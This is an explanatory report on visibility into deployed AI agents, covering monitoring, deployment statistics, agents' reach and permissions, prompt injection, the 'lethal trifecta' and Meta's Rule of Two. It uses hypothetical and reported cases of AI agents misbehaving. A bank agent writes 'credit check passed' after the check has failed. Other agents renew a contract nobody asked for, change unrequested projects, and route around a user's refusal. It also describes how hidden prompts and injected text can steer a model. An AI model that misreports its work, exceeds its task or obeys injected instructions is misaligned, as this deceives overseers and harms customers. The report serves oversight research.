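# Visibility into deployed AI agents: what they can reach and how their actions can be monitored

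## What it means to have visibility into an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. For example, a program that looks up a customer's income, fills in a mortgage application and submits it is an agent, while a chatbot that explains how mortgages work is not. Companies run agents on real data and live systems, where an agent can take several consequential actions before anyone notices the first. Visibility is the information people have about who runs an agent and for what purpose, how it works and what it does.

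*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to do so. An image classifier has very little agency, and the paper does not count a language model on its own as an agent. Scaffolding can make the model more of an agent. It is the surrounding software that structures calls to the model, keeps a memory and connects the tools.

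### One run of a bank's agent

A bank might use an agent to check new customers. A woman applies online for an account with a small overdraft and uploads a photograph of her passport. The scaffolding passes her application to a language model, together with the bank's written instructions. The model first writes that the name on the form has to match the passport, so it will check the passport first. This text is part of its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before it answers or acts.

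Next the model produces a tool call, which is one request to an outside program, in this case to read the passport file. The program runs, and the scaffolding adds the result (a name, a date of birth, a document number) to the model's input. The model then produces a second tool call, a query to a credit database that another firm operates, and the database returns a score. A third tool call writes to the bank's account system and opens an account with a £500 overdraft. The run ends with a welcome email.

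A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. A monitor is a person or program that checks the agent's actions or reasoning for faults. For instance, a bank might have a second AI model read every tool call before it reaches the account system and hold back any that would open an account without a credit score.

Now suppose the credit database fails to respond, but the model writes "credit check passed" and opens the account anyway. Anyone who reads the trace can see the empty result next to the false statement. The applicant sees only the welcome email. The firm that runs the credit database has at most a record of a failed query, and cannot tell what happened afterwards.

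The company that trained the model is the developer, and the bank, which runs the agent, is the deployer. Everyone else is an outsider, including the applicant, the credit firm, the banking regulator, independent evaluators and the general public. Chan and colleagues also call the builders of the scaffolding developers, but here the word means only the company that trains the model, to distinguish the bank from its supplier. One organisation can be both developer and deployer. Internal deployment is when a developer uses its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Chan and colleagues count such agents as deployed, and they think visibility may matter particularly when an organisation that society depends on, such as a bank or a cloud provider, builds and runs its own agents.

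### Visibility, and to whom

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. For the bank's agent, "where" is the account-opening process of a retail bank in a particular country, and "why" is to check new customers. "How" covers the model, its instructions, its tools and the permissions that come with them. "By whom" is the bank and, within it, the department responsible for the agent. Visibility also requires a record of what the agent did, since even a perfect description of its purpose would not have revealed the missing credit check. The measures they propose (identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs) provide information about both the agent's use and its actions.

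How visible an agent is depends on who is observing it. The deployer has the best view because it runs the system and can access the inputs and outputs by default, though it may choose not to store them to protect its users' privacy. A firm that provides a tool sees only the requests that reach its own service. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper of the same name, Chan adds that a third party may not even know it is dealing with an agent. The applicant at the bank could well be in that position.

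"Visibility" can also be confused with what the agent itself can see. That is a matter of the agent's reach, which covers the data it can read and the systems it can change, directly or through what it can obtain along the way. If the bank gives its agent the password to the mortgage records, the agent's reach grows, but nobody learns anything new about what it does. Detailed logging would show people more of what the agent does without extending its reach. The two overlap, however. An accurate list of the agent's permissions describes its reach, so having that list is part of visibility. A detailed log of this agent would also contain passport numbers and credit scores, so anyone reading it would learn about the customers too. Chan and colleagues warn that where agents act for people across many activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users.

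Explainability differs from visibility in that it concerns why a system generated a particular output. With full visibility, the bank could establish that its agent refused an overdraft after receiving a score of 540, but still not know why the model treated 540 as too low. Transparency is close to a synonym for visibility. Chan and colleagues prefer "visibility" because they believe it is somewhat more common in regulation.

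Testing the model before release can settle only part of this. Deployers attach tools and write instructions after the developer has finished, and two agents built on the same model can differ in both. Some harms also can't be seen in any single run. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long period, where bias may become apparent only in the aggregate. Similarly, a pattern in the bank's overdraft refusals might be visible across ten thousand cases but not in one.

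They acknowledge, however, that visibility has limits, since people harmed by an agent may understand what it did and still have no power to intervene.

### Observability in control theory

In control theory, a system is observable if one can work out its internal state from its outputs. Kalman introduced the concept in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He defined the state as the smallest set of numbers that one must specify now to predict the system's later behavior. The outputs are the quantities one can measure directly. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, gives an equivalent test, which requires every distinct initial state to produce a distinguishable course of outputs.

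For linear systems there is a simple calculation. Write the system as

dx/dt = Fx + Gu, y = Hx

where x is the list of n state variables, u the inputs and y the outputs. The matrix F describes how the state variables drive one another, G how the inputs act on them, and H which of them, in what mixture, reach the measuring instruments. In the simplest case F, G and H stay constant. Since the observer knows the inputs, their effect can be subtracted, which leaves y = Hx. Differentiating once gives dy/dt = HFx, differentiating again gives HF²x, and so on. Each of these is a measurable quantity on the left and a linear equation in the unknown x on the right. Stacking the first n of them produces the observability matrix, with rows

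H, HF, HF², …, HFⁿ⁻¹

and the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, so that there are as many independent equations as unknowns. Taking further derivatives does not help, because every later row is a combination of the earlier ones. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives the result in a slightly stronger form, in which the rank is the number of state variables that an observer can recover.

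Two water tanks show how the test works. Water flows from the first tank into the second, and drains out of the second. With x₁ and x₂ for the two levels and convenient units,

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

If the only gauge is on the first tank, then H = [1 0] and HF = [−1 0]. The second row is the first with its sign changed, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. The level in the second tank never affects the first tank or the gauge, so the readings are identical whether the second tank starts empty or full. If the gauge is on the second tank instead, then H = [0 1] and HF = [1 −1], which are independent. The observer reads x₂ directly and obtains x₁ by adding the reading to its rate of change. Both setups have one gauge, but the observer can recover the unmeasured level only when it affects the gauge's reading.

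The hidden part of a system can be a combination of quantities rather than a single component. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit that contains an inductor and a capacitor, with voltage as the input and current as the output. If the components are suitably matched, the current depends on the difference between the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but not on their sum. The voltage continually changes this sum, but measuring the current cannot reveal the sum's value. Gilbert (1963) states the general point that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that one cannot determine from the available outputs.

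Software engineers later borrowed the term and loosened it. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a chapter for people who run large software systems, defines observability as a measure of how well one can understand and explain any state the system can get into, however novel, without writing new code to investigate it. In monitoring in the older sense, by contrast, engineers guess in advance how a system might fail and set thresholds for those failures. At the bank, an alarm for accounts without a credit score would be monitoring, while observability would let engineers ask a new question after the fact, such as which accounts the agent opened within a minute of a database failure. The definition is contested. Other vendors of observability tools use the word as a synonym for the data they already collect (metrics, logs and traces). The chapter objects strongly to that usage and acknowledges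 that its writers sell tools in the same market.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The control-theory result depends on having F and H. Kalman's method for reconstructing a hidden state in the shortest time runs an exact copy of the system's dynamics alongside the system and corrects the copy whenever its predicted output differs from the measured output. Nobody has such a model for an AI agent. There is no agreed list of state variables for the bank's agent and its surroundings, and no equation for how those variables change, so the rank cannot be computed.

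A language model on its own is easier to observe than this suggests. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, treat the model as a dynamical system whose state is the most recent stretch of text, up to a fixed length. As the model adds each new word fragment, the oldest one drops out. An observer who has all the text therefore has the state, and only one course of internal activity is compatible with it. The usual rank test for nonlinear systems requires a smoothness that language models lack, but this argument does not need the test. The access is modest, because someone who also has the model could recompute every internal value and still not know what any of them means.

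The result fails when part of the text is hidden from the user. A system prompt consists of instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text, often without showing them to the user. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different one-token system prompts on two small models and compared the first 100 tokens of output. The largest group of prompts that produced identical text made up about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user prompt optimised to expose the differences reduced the largest group to about 1% on GPT-2, a great improvement but still not observability. They also constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B's answer match the ordinary one at first but then direct the reader to a suspicious link. Both models are old and weak, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current ones, but it is still true that good behaviour so far does not identify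 the instructions behind it.

An agent's state includes a good deal that is not text in the model's input, such as the contents of the account system or files left over from earlier runs. When the agent makes a tool call to the account system, the trace is the same whether the account came out right or wrong, unless the system returns some result. Even a complete trace records only what passed between the model and its tools, so someone who wants to know the outcome has to check the account itself.

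In practice the bank needs answers to particular questions, such as whether the agent compared the name on the form with the name on the passport, rather than the agent's full state. Control theory has a weaker condition for this, called functional observability, which holds when one chosen function of the state can be recovered from the outputs. There is no formula for checking this in agents either, so researchers have to measure by experiment how often a monitor gets the answer right.

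### Five notions that come apart

Discussions of AI agents often confuse several properties that can vary separately. The table defines each one and gives a case from the bank example where it is high while another is low.

| Notion | Definition | High, while another is low |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of deployment | How many agents run, for how long, in how many settings, and how many actions they take | Breadth high, reach low: thousands of agents draft answers from public leaflets, with no access to customer files |
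| Reach | The data an agent can read and the systems it can change, directly or through what it can obtain on the way | Reach high, breadth low: one agent runs once a month with an administrator's password to the account system |
| Visibility | Information about where, why, how and by whom an agent is used, and what it does | Visibility high, monitorability low: the bank keeps every trace, but nothing in a trace shows whether the model compared the two names or merely wrote that it had |
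| Monitorability | The degree to which a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is doing wrong | Monitorability high, oversight low: a monitor reliably flags missing credit checks, but staff read the flags a day after the money has gone |
| Oversight | Seeing what an agent does, understanding it, and being able to stop or correct it in time | Oversight high, visibility to outsiders low: an officer checks and approves every new account, while the regulator does not know that the bank uses an agent |

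Oversight is the most demanding of these, and greater breadth alone can weaken it. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to read a trace and approve the account. Reviewing 40 applications a day takes two hours, but reviewing 40,000 takes 2,000 hours, or 250 officers working eight-hour days, even though each agent has the same reach and leaves the same trace.

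## How widely AI agents are deployed

Published figures on the breadth of deployment use different units, and two units can disagree about which of two deployments is the larger.

### Units of breadth

The usual measures of deployment are the number of agents running at one moment, sessions, hours of unsupervised work, tool calls, organisations and sectors. A session is one sitting with an agent and may include several instructions from the user. The average number of agents running at one moment equals the number that start per hour multiplied by the average number of hours each one runs. An average of 30,000 could therefore mean 30,000 agents working around the clock, or nearly 58 million 45-second runs a day. Hours of unsupervised work include time the agent spends waiting for a slow program. A count of organisations gives a firm with one agent the same weight as a firm with ten thousand.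 A count of sectors shows how widely agents have spread, but not how much work they do in each sector.

Suppose the bank that uses an agent to check new customers handles 500 applications a day, and each run takes a minute and makes four tool calls. A software company has only 20 coding runs a day, but each takes 45 minutes and makes 300 tool calls. The bank's deployment is 25 times larger measured by runs, but the software company's is three times larger measured by tool calls (6,000 against 2,000) and also has more hours of work (15 against about eight). If these were the only two deployments, software would make up 4% of agent activity measured by runs and 75% measured by tool calls.

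### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is among the more detailed accounts of how people use agents. It draws on two sources of data about the use of Anthropic's Claude models. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude. The API serves thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls there. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers could follow whole sessions in it, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

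To protect users' privacy, Claude, rather than the researchers, read each sampled tool call and the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Claude estimated, among other things, the risk of the action and whether a person was involved. The researchers then grouped similar actions, calculated averages for each group, and excluded groups with too few tool calls or customers. They checked Claude's estimates against internal data where possible. The working times below are direct measurements, but the figures for complexity, risk and human involvement are Claude's estimates.

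A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. This percentile depends partly on who is using the product.

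Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each release. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its internal data offer some support for this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

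METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic's data records how long the agent works, so an agent that does five hours of human work in 20 minutes appears as a 20-minute turn. The researchers say that the two figures are not directly comparable, so the gap between five hours and 45 minutes doesn't measure unused autonomy.

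By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

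This is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more human input, as the researchers acknowledge. An interruption also shows only that someone was watching at that moment, so the 91% of turns without one could have been closely supervised or not supervised. Not every interruption catches a fault, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% came because the user had already received enough help.

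Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. However, Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and some product features encourage it to stop. This safeguard also depends on the agent noticing that it is unsure, so it would not help with an agent that writes "credit check passed" after the check has failed.

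On the API, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on minimal ones (87%). When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper estimate, and at least a quarter of tool calls had no visible human involvement.

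Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) seems to conflict with this, reporting that 77% of companies' use of Claude through the API involved automation patterns. Both can be right, because someone who delegates a whole task and reads the result afterwards has automated the task and is still involved in it.

Claude also scored each API action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 that it could cause substantial harm. Most actions scored low on risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Among the published examples, planting backdoors to steal access keys scored highest for risk, at 6.0, and scored 8.0 for autonomy. The researchers believe that many such actions were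 security tests. They use the scores to compare actions, so a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

### What the study leaves out

The most serious gap is that Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same run. Each sampled tool call comes with the conversation so far, so Claude might notice that a new account followed a failed credit check. But the researchers cannot tell how long the run lasted, how many calls it made, or whether another agent took over afterwards. They also cannot see what happens outside the API. For example, a bank employee might review every account before it opens, and Claude would then overstate the agent's independence. Nor can the researchers tell whether a financial trade is real or simulated.

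The sample also favours agents that make many tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls but may have made up a different share of deployments. All of the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, a sign of the shift towards tools that act on live systems. The study includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. Anthropic says non-interactive use, which the study excludes, is a substantial share of activity,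 and people are presumably least likely to be watching the agent during such use.

### Counts of firms, agents and commits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports an online survey of 1,719 people, conducted by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The respondents were individual employees, who may know little about what other departments are doing.

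Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In research published by Anthropic, 57% of organisations said they deployed agents for multi-stage workflows. "Deploying" is an easier test to pass than "scaling", and Anthropic, which asked the question, sells the models. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of firms, so the gap between their results does not measure growth.

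Which uses of agents seem most common also depends on whether one counts respondents or tool calls. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, however, no field other than software accounted for more than a few percent. Both findings can be true if coding agents make far more calls than agents that search company documents.

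Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. That averages about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* specifies that the 30,000 covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the total may be higher. Anthropic published the count alongside a measure of how far Claude has automated the company's AI research.

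Sales figures are a poorer guide because revenue includes chatbots as well as agents. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing reported more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from more than 950 in the preceding period (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Users of Claude's enterprise product who do not write code bring in under $75 a month on average (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026). At that rate, a customer would need more than 110 such users to reach $100,000 in a year, whereas a few engineers who run agents all day might bring in as much.

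Agents also leave public traces that outsiders can count. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, each saved change is called a commit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Claude Code makes 4.5% of public commits, or 2.6 million a week. At that share, public commits would total about 58 million a week. The article gives a total of 275 million for GitHub as a whole, so the figures are consistent only if nearly four-fifths of commits are private. Counting commits also misses agents whose commits aren't labeled as an agent's, and all agents used for work other than coding.

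### Why developers do most of the counting

Every request to a model that a developer hosts passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore compare thousands of customers, while each deployer sees only its own agents. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) says that only AI providers have a direct view of what people do with their tools. These providers also have commercial reasons to keep the data private, and obligations to the customers whose work it contains. So a company with a stake in the answer usually chooses what to measure and when to publish it. Anthropic is unusually frank about its study's limitations, but an outsider still could not repeat the study.

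Deployers can supply some of the missing data. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, combines Claude Code usage records with GitHub activity to study how long agents work between human inputs. Jellyfish sells software to engineering teams, and its data set is also proprietary, but Claude Code's developer did not do the measuring.

An independent count would have to start with a common definition of an agent and report several units together. Deployers would need to attach a shared run number to every request, so that the counter could join tool calls into runs even when an agent uses models from two developers. They would also have to separate tests from real work. Someone outside the company would need access to a random sample of the records, under privacy rules, to check whether labels such as "human involved" were correct. The count would still miss models that people download and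 run on their own machines, where no developer sees the requests, so surveys of deployers would have to cover those.

Anthropic has given an outside group this depth of access. It provided METR with internal data and staff interviews for an analysis, published in November 2026, of how fast the company's AI development was moving. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. An outside count of agents would also be harder to check if the developer decided what the counter could publish.

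### From wide use to high risk

The expected harm from a deployment is the number of runs multiplied by the chance that a run fails and by the average cost of a failure, so risk does not necessarily grow in line with the number of agents. Suppose an agent answers a million routine questions a month, and one answer in a thousand is wrong at a cost of £5. The expected loss is £5,000 a month. Another agent makes 100 large payments a month with the same error rate, but each error costs £5 million. Its expected loss is £500,000 a month, 100 times that of the first agent, although it runs one ten-thousandth as often.

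How widely agents are deployed still matters, because it multiplies the risk of each run. Claude judged only 0.8% of the API actions in Anthropic's sample irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million, that is about 8,000 actions. Many of them may have been trivial, since the category includes sending an email to a customer. If thousands of agents use the same model, one flaw in it could also affect them all on the same day, and the average loss per run would not reflect this risk.

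Usage data are least informative about rare, dangerous deployments. Anthropic's privacy rules exclude any group of actions that only a few customers perform, so a single firm that let an agent control a chemical plant would probably not appear in the published groups, and the overall figures could still look reassuring. Judging the risk of such a deployment requires knowing what the agent can read and change, which a count of agents or customers does not show.

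## What data and systems an agent can reach

An agent's reach is the data and systems it can access. Two agents may run equally often on the same model but differ in reach, with one able only to read public leaflets and the other able to delete customers' accounts.

### Grades of reach

Access comes in several grades, and mistakes are harder to undo in some than in others.

| Grade | Example at a bank | Undoing a mistake |
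|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up a customer's income | Nothing has changed, but nobody can take back data that the agent has passed on |
| Writing | Open an account or delete a record | Possible if the bank keeps backups |
| Running code | Run a script over the customer database | Depends on what the script touched |
| Spending | Pay a supplier's invoice | Difficult once the money has left |
| Communicating outward | Email an applicant | The recipient keeps the message |
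| Delegating | Start ten more agents and give each a login | Someone has to find and stop every agent and cancel every login |

The grades overlap. An agent that can run code can often do everything else in the table, since a program it writes can read, delete or send whatever the computer's permissions allow.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, defines three measures of a deployment. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone else has to make a decision. If an agent summarises customers' cases and drafts replies, requiring staff to approve each reply limits what the agent can complete alone. But the agent has already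 read the sensitive records, and might disclose them by another route.

### Permission, reach and use

Permission is what someone has allowed an agent to do, reach is what it can technically do, and use is what it has done. Use always falls within reach, but permission may differ from both. If a bank forbids its account-opening agent to look at mortgage records, but the agent's login works on the mortgage system, the agent's reach is wider than its permission. If the login has expired, the agent may be unable to reach a system it has permission to use.

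A log of tool calls records which data and systems an agent has used. Six months of harmless entries do not show that the agent's reach is narrow, because it may have access to others that it has never tried to use.

Even an agent that stays within its permissions may do something that nobody asked for. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from a software practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well.

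### Least privilege and inherited rights

The standard advice on access is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges necessary for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Engineers can list in advance the privileges a payroll program needs, because they wrote every step. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its needs are harder to predict and people are tempted to grant too much access. OpenAI recommends granting access task by task, using a short-lived credential (a digital key) for one resource and one purpose. If the task requires more access, someone has to approve it.

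Many agents start with the same access as the person who runs them. If an employee runs an agent on her laptop under her own account, the operating system treats the agent's actions as hers. Unless some other control restricts it, the agent can open her payroll files, her email and anything else she can open, even if she only asked it to rename some photographs. Salerno and colleagues note that agents have to rely on the permission models of operating systems, which were not designed for such fine distinctions. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent an identity separate from the employee's. This helps to record who authorised an action and lets the company give the agent fewer rights than the employee has.

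### The confused deputy

Borrowed rights cause another problem when a program acts for more than one party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

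Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

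An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's rights is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler, but worse in one respect. The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, so the engineers knew which part of the input came from the user. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge instructions by where they came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Capabilities would still limit what such an agent could misuse, but a model that holds two of them might use the wrong one.

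### Reach as a graph

Suppose the bank gives an IT support agent direct access to the ticket queue, the staff directory, the technical handbook and the server logs. An engineer once left a working credential in the logs, and it opens three repositories of the bank's code. One repository holds the scripts that update the live database of customers' accounts, and the bank's systems automatically run any change to those scripts.

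To find the agent's effective reach, draw each system as a point, with an arrow from one to another wherever access to the first is enough to gain access to the second. Begin with the direct grants, add every system that an arrow leads to, and repeat until nothing new appears:

4 → 4 + 3 = 7 → 7 + 1 = 8

The agent's direct reach is four systems, and its effective reach is eight. Each arrow depends on the grade of access. The agent can obtain the credential by reading the logs, but it has to write to the repository to change the database. If the credential were read-only, the agent could not reach the database and its effective reach would be seven. If the engineer cancelled the credential, the effective reach would fall to four. The route to the database begins with read-only access to some logs, which a reviewer might well have approved with little scrutiny. The staff directory and the customer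 database each count as one system, so a reach of eight is not necessarily twice as dangerous as a reach of four.

An agent can reach some data only by combining two grants of access. For example, if one system holds an encrypted backup of the customer records and another holds the key, an agent needs access to both systems to read the records. A reviewer who approves grants one at a time will miss this access, because neither grant exposes the records on its own.

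### Risky combinations of access

An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An outsider who controls some of the untrusted content can use it to instruct the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but most email assistants meet them all. Willison warns that people who combine tools from different suppliers can create the trifecta themselves, and that the suppliers can do nothing to protect them.

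He is also sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

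- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders (B and C), by working in a test environment without real data (A and C), or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session, for instance by browsing the internet first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

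The bank's account-opening agent has all three properties, because it reads documents that strangers upload, queries credit records and opens accounts. Under Meta's rule it would need supervision.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of "change state" because his trifecta covers only the theft of data. He also objected that Meta's diagram marks as safe an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things, provided it has no private data. That label seems wrong, because an agent that edits the bank's public website after reading visitors' comments has no private data, but a hostile comment could still lead it to post false information about the bank. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it protects against an agent's own mistakes.

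### The spread of tools that act

The best evidence on how agents' reach is changing comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which examined 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a small program that offers agents one or more tools. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used Claude to sort the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time.

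Action tools rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the same percentages for the action tools "that agents use", which makes the download figures sound like a measure of what agents do.

Downloads measure tool use only indirectly, because an agent may never call the tools on a server that someone has installed. Stein had download figures for 3,854 servers, with 42,498 tools, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers six action tools and four perception tools, someone who installs it only to read data still adds six to the action count. The 65% figure is therefore closer to a measure of what newly installed servers let agents do than of what agents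 did. It also leaves out servers that firms host remotely or keep private, and Stein cautions that it may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

Still, the shift is large, and it was larger among tools from registered companies, where the action share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. This growth makes it harder to tell from a list of tools what an agent can reach, because a browser tool can reach whatever sites the user has logged into, whereas a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose.

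Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as systems administration. Finance was an exception. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found signs that AI had helped build 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and expects counts of public tools to stop being useful if agents start to make their own as they need them.

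### What practitioners allow

Salerno and colleagues studied how people decide what access to grant an agent. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 56.1% wanted finer-grained controls over permissions or resources, and 57.9% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data.

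The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. Respondents could also tick "finer-grained controls" on a list without giving anything up. The 56.1% amounts to 60 people, which shows that the wish is common in this group but not how common it is among programmers generally.

The answers describe what people would permit, which may differ from what their agents can reach. Someone who would never grant access to sensitive data may still run an agent under an account that can open it. Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, which is also a little worrying because the IT support agent's route to the production database started with reading logs.

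Finer controls would help only if people used them well. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. An experiment by Yan that they also cite is more troubling. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval or automated review did, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

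Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusal. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean to forbid only that action or any approach that needs the password, and Salerno and colleagues argue that users need a better way to indicate which they mean.

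### Containment as an alternative to monitoring

An agent with a narrow enough reach may not need monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen favour monitoring, but they acknowledge the objection that companies should instead constrain agents by limiting their capabilities and keeping them in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running programs.

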